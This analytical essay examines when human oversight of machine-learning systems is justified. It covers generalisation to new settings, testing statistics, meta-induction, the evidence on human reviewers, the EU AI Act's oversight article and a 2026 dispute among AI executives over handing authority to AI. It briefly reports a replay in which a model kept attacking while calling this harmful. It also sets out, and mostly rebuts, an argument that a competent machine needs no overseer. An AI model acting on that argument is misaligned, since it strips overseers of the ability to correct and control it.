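Spelda and Stritecky describe deployment as a contract between people and a model. They call the human judgement that a new setting resembles the old ones the first tier, and the model's own generalisation the second. Ordinary training needs only a narrow form of the human judgement, that the next hospital will be like the ones so far, while invariant risk minimisation needs a broad form, that there is a limit to how much hospitals can differ. More statistics cannot justify either form, because the usual theorems assume that all the cases come from one distribution, or at least that their order makes no difference, which is what the hospital wanted to find out. Spelda and Stritecky add that an inference is no more or less justified when a machine draws it instead of a person. People make the first-tier judgement at present, but this account does not require a person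 to make it.

In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) argues that machine learning always depends on theory, in the broad sense of prior ideas about what the data represent. Andrews criticises, for example, a report by the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute that describes the standard method as searching a large dataset for patterns "without taking into account anything about where the data came from". Andrews replies that nobody can generalise from observations without first deciding what to measure, what to leave out and which observations count as instances of the same thing.

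Andrews's main example is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists already knew that if two amino acids far apart in the chain tend to change together across related proteins, they may touch when the protein folds. The AlphaFold team therefore gave the program sets of related sequences, along with the known structures of similar proteins. The program learned a great deal from this material, but biologists already had good reason to think the material was relevant.

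Termine, Ratti and Facchini, in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, conclude nearly the opposite about building models. By "theory" they mean only knowledge of the science in which people will use the model. They compare machine learning with a standard model of epidemics, which divides a population into those who can catch a disease, those who have it, and those who can no longer catch or spread it. Every term in that model has a biological meaning, and nobody could write its equations without knowing how infections spread. The adjustable numbers in a neural network need no such meaning. Engineers choose a type of network largely by whether the data are images or text, whatever the images show. Early programs that separated cancer-causing mutations from harmless ones gave each a score between 0 and 1, and their developers usually chose the cut-off between the two groups for technical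 reasons. But Termine and colleagues agree with Andrews that scientists need subject knowledge to use the finished model.

The two views rest on different definitions of theory, so they conflict less than they seem to. An engineer who knows nothing about lungs could train a pneumonia detector on whatever files a hospital sent. But someone at the hospital chose to include X-rays and diagnoses, and an engineer who doesn't recognise a hook won't crop it out. An engineer can build a model that passes its test without subject knowledge, but it is much harder to build one that also works somewhere else.

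The philosopher Paul Humphreys thought that machine learning was pushing scientists out of the centre of science, because a neural network builds internal representations that people may be unable to translate into their own concepts. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) restates this as a worry about control and sets two conditions for control. The tracking condition is that a tool's behaviour must conform to the standards of the field. The tracing condition is that somebody in the field must be able to explain how the tool reached its result. Biologists who copy DNA with the polymerase chain reaction meet both conditions, since they can check and explain each step. Control comes in degrees, and having a person in the loop does not guarantee it.

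Ratti replies to Humphreys that opacity matters for some goals and not for others. It matters to a biologist who wants to explain how a cancer develops, because she cannot work out the mechanism from a network with a huge number of features. If she only wants to sort tumours into types, she can compare the network's types with clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing how it arrived at them. Ratti also points out that the internal representations are only one part of a system, and that people still define the problem, prepare the data and decide how to measure success.

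This is a good answer for tumours from laboratories that someone has checked, but checking the output gives scientists control only under the conditions in which they check it. If the network relied on a quirk of one laboratory's equipment, the tumour types it identified could agree with the clinical measurements until the equipment changed.

### The argument for doing without overseers

If people's main contribution is to judge whether a new setting is similar enough, a machine that could judge this for itself might seem to make them unnecessary:

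1. People have to oversee a machine because it cannot tell when background conditions have changed in a way that matters.
2. A machine with good relevance judgement could tell.
3. So a machine with good relevance judgement would need no overseer.

The first premise is close to Spelda and Stritecky's view, although they do not claim that this is the only reason for oversight. The second is nearly true by definition. Some people in the AI industry would add that keeping an overseer could then be wrong. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Madison Mills (2026) describes the view of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and others that if AI proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps immoral, for people to insist on staying in charge. Supporters argue by analogy that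 if statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, or not at all.

The conclusion follows only if people have no other reason to oversee a machine. One other reason is that a machine may notice a problem without acting on it. In the AI Security Institute's replay, for example, Claude Mythos 5 continued attacking even though it often said, when asked separately, that this would be harmful. Similarly, a machine could notice that a clinic's lighting had changed and still grade the photographs.

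### How much testing would be enough?

Before dismissing its overseers, a hospital would want evidence that the machine's judgement is good. Suppose the machine handles 3,000 independent cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{3000}$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, we can set this chance to 5%:

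$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.001.$$

The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the machine fails in fewer than about one case in 1,000. To show that it fails in fewer than one case in a million, the hospital would need about three million cases without a failure.

Both results hold only if later cases resemble the ones in the test. The hospital has learned that the machine fails in fewer than one case in 1,000, other things being equal. The test therefore still relies on the ceteris paribus clause that the machine was supposed to deal with.

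A test on 3,000 cases is weaker evidence than it appears, because it is meant to show whether the machine can cope with new settings. If the cases came from ten hospitals, the machine has faced only ten settings. Solving $(1-p)^{10} = 0.05$ gives a failure rate of about 26%, so a machine with a perfect record at ten hospitals could still fail at one new hospital in four. Even this figure assumes that the ten were a random sample of the places where the machine will work.

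Nobody has tested a radiologist in 3,000 hospitals, so it would be unfair to demand that kind of proof before a machine works unsupervised, since no doctor could provide it either. But we have watched many doctors move between hospitals and have a fair idea of how they go wrong. Developers replace AI models every few months, and one version's record may not apply to the next.

Spelda and Stritecky suggest giving up the search for proof that a method is reliable, and settling for a guarantee that it will do nearly as well as the best method available. They take the guarantee from Gerhard Schurz, who also distinguished the kinds of ceteris paribus clause. His procedure, called meta-induction, keeps a record of how well several methods have predicted so far and combines their next predictions. If method $i$ has accumulated a success score of $a_i$ over $n$ rounds, and there are $m$ methods,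 its weight is

$$w_i = e^{\eta a_i}, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{8 \ln m}{n+1}}.$$

For example, if one method was right in 90 of the last 100 rounds and another in 80, then $\eta$ is about 0.23 and the better method gets about 91% of the weight. The combined success rate is at most $1.78\sqrt{\ln m / n}$ below the best single method's. With ten methods, the maximum gap is 8.5 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 2.7 points after 10,000. This bound holds even if the future doesn't resemble the past.

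A program could run this procedure, with human experts among the methods it compares, so a machine could take over some of the first tier. But the guarantee is only relative to the methods being combined, so if they all fail at the new hospital, the combination fails too. The program also has to find out after each round which methods were right. Spelda and Stritecky are particularly concerned with cases where nobody can find this out, such as when scientists use a model to reconstruct the distant past. A hospital can usually learn who had pneumonia, but by then it may have sent some of those patients home.

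### Machines that check machines

The overseer could be another machine. Suppose a detector is wrong about one patient in 100, and a second model misses one in ten of the detector's mistakes. If the second model is equally likely to miss any of them, only one patient in 1,000 is left with an uncaught mistake. The second model also costs little to run, and its accuracy doesn't drop over long periods of use.

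However, the two models may have the same blind spots. If both learned from X-rays taken with one brand of scanner, both could make errors on X-rays from a new brand. Current models from several companies failed the same version of a question about spatial relations, but meaningless text affected different models on different questions. Using models with different training should therefore help, but their errors may not be independent.

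Requiring an overseer also leads to a regress. If the detector needs one because nobody can prove that its judgement is sound, then the model that checks it needs one for the same reason, and so does the next. Human oversight has the same structure. A head of department checks the radiologist, a hospital board checks the head of department, and a regulator checks the board. Any of them can be wrong, and the arrangement works as well as it does because they have different information and interests. Engineers could try to arrange machines in the same way. No chain of checks ends in certainty, which is a reason for caution about any overseer, but the regress gives no reason to think that the last one must be human.

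### How good are human overseers?

People often do badly at checking machines. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average the combination did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Both fit the overall pattern, in which people improved the AI's results when they were better than it at the task and tended to make them worse when they were not.

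*The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) reviews earlier studies with similar results, in which algorithms outperformed experts at some medical diagnoses, at predicting which defendants would break the conditions of their release, and at predicting how productive workers would be. Giving people an algorithm's recommendation sometimes made their predictions less accurate. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. When they overruled it, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better.

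People also accept bad advice. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists fell from about 82% to about 45%.

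An overseer can be useful without being better than the machine on average, as long as they catch some of its mistakes. But review becomes less useful as machines improve. Suppose a machine is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects half of those mistakes but wrongly overturns 1% of the correct answers. The reviewer removes ten errors and adds about ten, so the total barely changes. If the machine is wrong in only two cases, the same reviewer removes one error and adds about ten. The AI systems in these experiments were much weaker than current ones, so people who review every answer from a current model may do more harm than the experiments suggest.

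These experiments did not test whether people can notice that a whole setting has changed, so they do not show that people are useless at it. Iakovlev and Liang discuss a classic example of this skill. A formula may predict very well whether somebody will go to the cinema next week, but anyone who knows that the person has a broken leg will predict better. In conversation, a doctor can learn similarly important facts that are unavailable to an algorithm with a fixed list of inputs.

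They built a mathematical model to find out how much this advantage is worth. In one version, the algorithm sees the same 90% of the facts about every person, while the human sees only the 10% that are most useful for the particular person. If nobody knows in advance which of the unusual facts matter, then under mild conditions a person who wants an accurate assessment should still prefer the algorithm once there are at least 14 facts. As the number of facts grows, the average benefit of tailoring them to the person shrinks toward zero.

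Iakovlev and Liang accept that their result can fail when people know in advance that a fact matters, as everyone knows that a broken leg affects a trip to the cinema. It can also fail when only a few facts are relevant and the person can disclose them all. The human advantage therefore depends on judging relevance well, which the machine in our argument also does. A current language model can also ask a patient questions and find out about the broken leg, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of inputs. If a machine with this judgement existed, it would remove the best reason for having a person review each decision.

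### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require human oversight of "high-risk" systems, however capable they are. This category includes many systems used in hiring, education, policing and border control. Developers must design them so that overseers can understand their limits, notice unexpected behaviour, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Overseers must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

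These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Jordan Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation moves the date to 2 December 2027 for eight categories of use but leaves the oversight duty unchanged. For high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the whole Act takes effect. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the Act for demanding too much of high-risk systems and thinks the changes have only given Brussels more time.

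Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every decision. The main exception is identifying people at a distance, for example by their faces, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In other cases, the amount of oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. A hospital or an employer could therefore have people check samples of decisions and watch for changes in the setting, which would avoid much of the harm reviewers do by overturning correct answers. The article aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it contains no exemption for a machine with excellent judgement, though somebody might argue that such a machine no longer poses those risks.

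### Who decides what the machine is for?

A factor is relevant only for some purpose, so a machine cannot work out what matters until it has one. Ratti gives examples of how much this leaves for people to settle. Developers often want a single score that combines a model's precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) with its recall (the share of real cases it finds). The usual formula is

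$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\beta^2 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives more importance to recall. Consider two pneumonia detectors:

| | Precision | Recall | Score with β = 0.5 | Score with β = 1 | Score with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about raising alarms | 90% | 60% | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Quick to raise alarms | 60% | 90% | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

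The X-rays cannot show which detector is better, because that depends on how bad it is to miss a case compared with raising a false alarm. Other choices involve trade-offs. Data from a poor district may make a dataset more representative but have many gaps, so a developer may have to accept lower data quality to include those patients.

One reply is that people's purposes are facts about the world, and a machine could learn them like any others. It could study what doctors and patients have chosen in the past, or ask them. People also often set goals for experts without overseeing their work. A patient who wants a hip to stop hurting does not supervise the surgeon. A machine with good judgement would also understand that the hospital wanted fewer missed cases, other things being equal, and did not want every visitor X-rayed.

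This reply is right that setting a goal takes much less work than supervising, but it works best when people agree about the goal and can tell later whether the machine met it. *Golem.AI* (2025) describes what happens otherwise. To show that a machine makes better hiring or sentencing decisions than people, we need to know which decisions are good. If we judge the machine against past human decisions, we can show only that it resembles the people it was supposed to improve on, and people disagree about what other standard to use. The essay concludes that checking such a machine "requires the very judgment we hoped to avoid". The same problem applies to the choice of $\beta$, though not to a pneumonia detector, whose diagnoses doctors can compare with later tests.

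People's goals can also change to suit the machine. Ratti observes that molecular biologists traditionally wanted to explain mechanisms, while machine learning is much better at prediction and classification. Biologists who adopt it may come to value those aims more because their tools achieve them. A machine that learned its goal from these biologists' work would then learn a preference that machines had helped to create. Someone therefore needs the authority to object that this was not the purpose of biology.

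### Competence and authority

Predicting everyone's wishes perfectly would not give a machine the right to decide for them. A competent adult can refuse an operation even when the surgeon is right that it would help, because the patient has the authority to decide. Similarly, a town may vote for a worse bus route than the one a traffic engineer recommends. Competence doesn't make a machine accountable either. If a machine wrongly refuses somebody a loan, that person needs someone who can explain the decision, reverse it and pay compensation.

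Albert and Brown (2024), in *Beyond the Iudex Threshold*, think a human overseer should act as a machine's conscience. Their reason resembles the qualification problem, in that no programmer can write down every legal and social rule a machine might need to follow. People also use judgement about when to apply a rule strictly and when to show mercy. They think machines lack this kind of judgement, so a person has to supply it once a machine makes decisions its programmers did not anticipate. They expect self-driving cars to need little oversight, because a car is unlikely to go beyond the task it was built for.

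This defence of oversight is weaker than it seems, because it depends on what machines cannot do. The right to correct a machine is safest if it does not depend on the machine being worse than us. If a machine learned when to be merciful, Albert and Brown's reason for oversight would be much weaker, but the patient would still have the right to refuse the operation.

A defender of the argument can answer that people are free to delegate. Voters in many countries let central bankers set interest rates without approving each decision, partly because they think experts do it better. A parliament could give a machine authority over some decisions in the same way, and then no person would need to check each one. But parliaments can usually change a central bank's instructions or take its powers back. If people kept that control over the machine, they would still be deciding where it may be used,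 which is one of the three jobs of an overseer.

Human overseers with the power to correct a machine would also have to understand it well enough to know when to use that power. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that in five, ten or 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore". They might then keep every legal right to correct the machines that run finance or government without knowing what to correct. Under Ratti's tracking and tracing conditions, people who can neither check a system against their own standards nor explain its results have little control over it, even if they have the legal right to correct it.

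### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies began to quarrel publicly over handing authority to AI. Madison Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to think that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety depend on a decision. He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

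Leaders of rival companies had been arguing against giving up control, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." In a lecture at Harvard the month before, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had criticised what he called a "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." He did not think everyone who shared the intuition welcomed it. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) is a version of the lecture, published as his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's.

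Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He compared the question with old arguments about autocracy, saying that faster decisions would not justify giving up self-government. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

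In his reply, Amodei distinguishes between governing and completing a task. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the phrase Altman had used that month about a gradual handover. He described his view as mixed on tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that more autonomy in such tasks is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives". He wanted possible limits on AI that builds the next AI systems with too little supervision, and on uses that destroy jobs faster than people can adapt.

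He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed about the slogans. The accusation is partly fair, because all these companies sell systems that do more and more work without a person checking each step. Altman and Wang could reasonably answer that a company can automate a lot of work and still oppose letting AI run society.

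Amodei and his critics publicly agree that being better at deciding does not give a machine the right to govern. The supporters of a handover whom Mills describes do seem to infer that a more competent machine should have authority, and their example of the self-driving car makes that inference look easier than it is. A passenger has already chosen the destination, and nearly everyone agrees that the car should avoid a crash. Many decisions are harder to classify. A program that allocates intensive-care beds completes a task, but if there are too few beds, it also decides whose life the hospital will try hardest to save.
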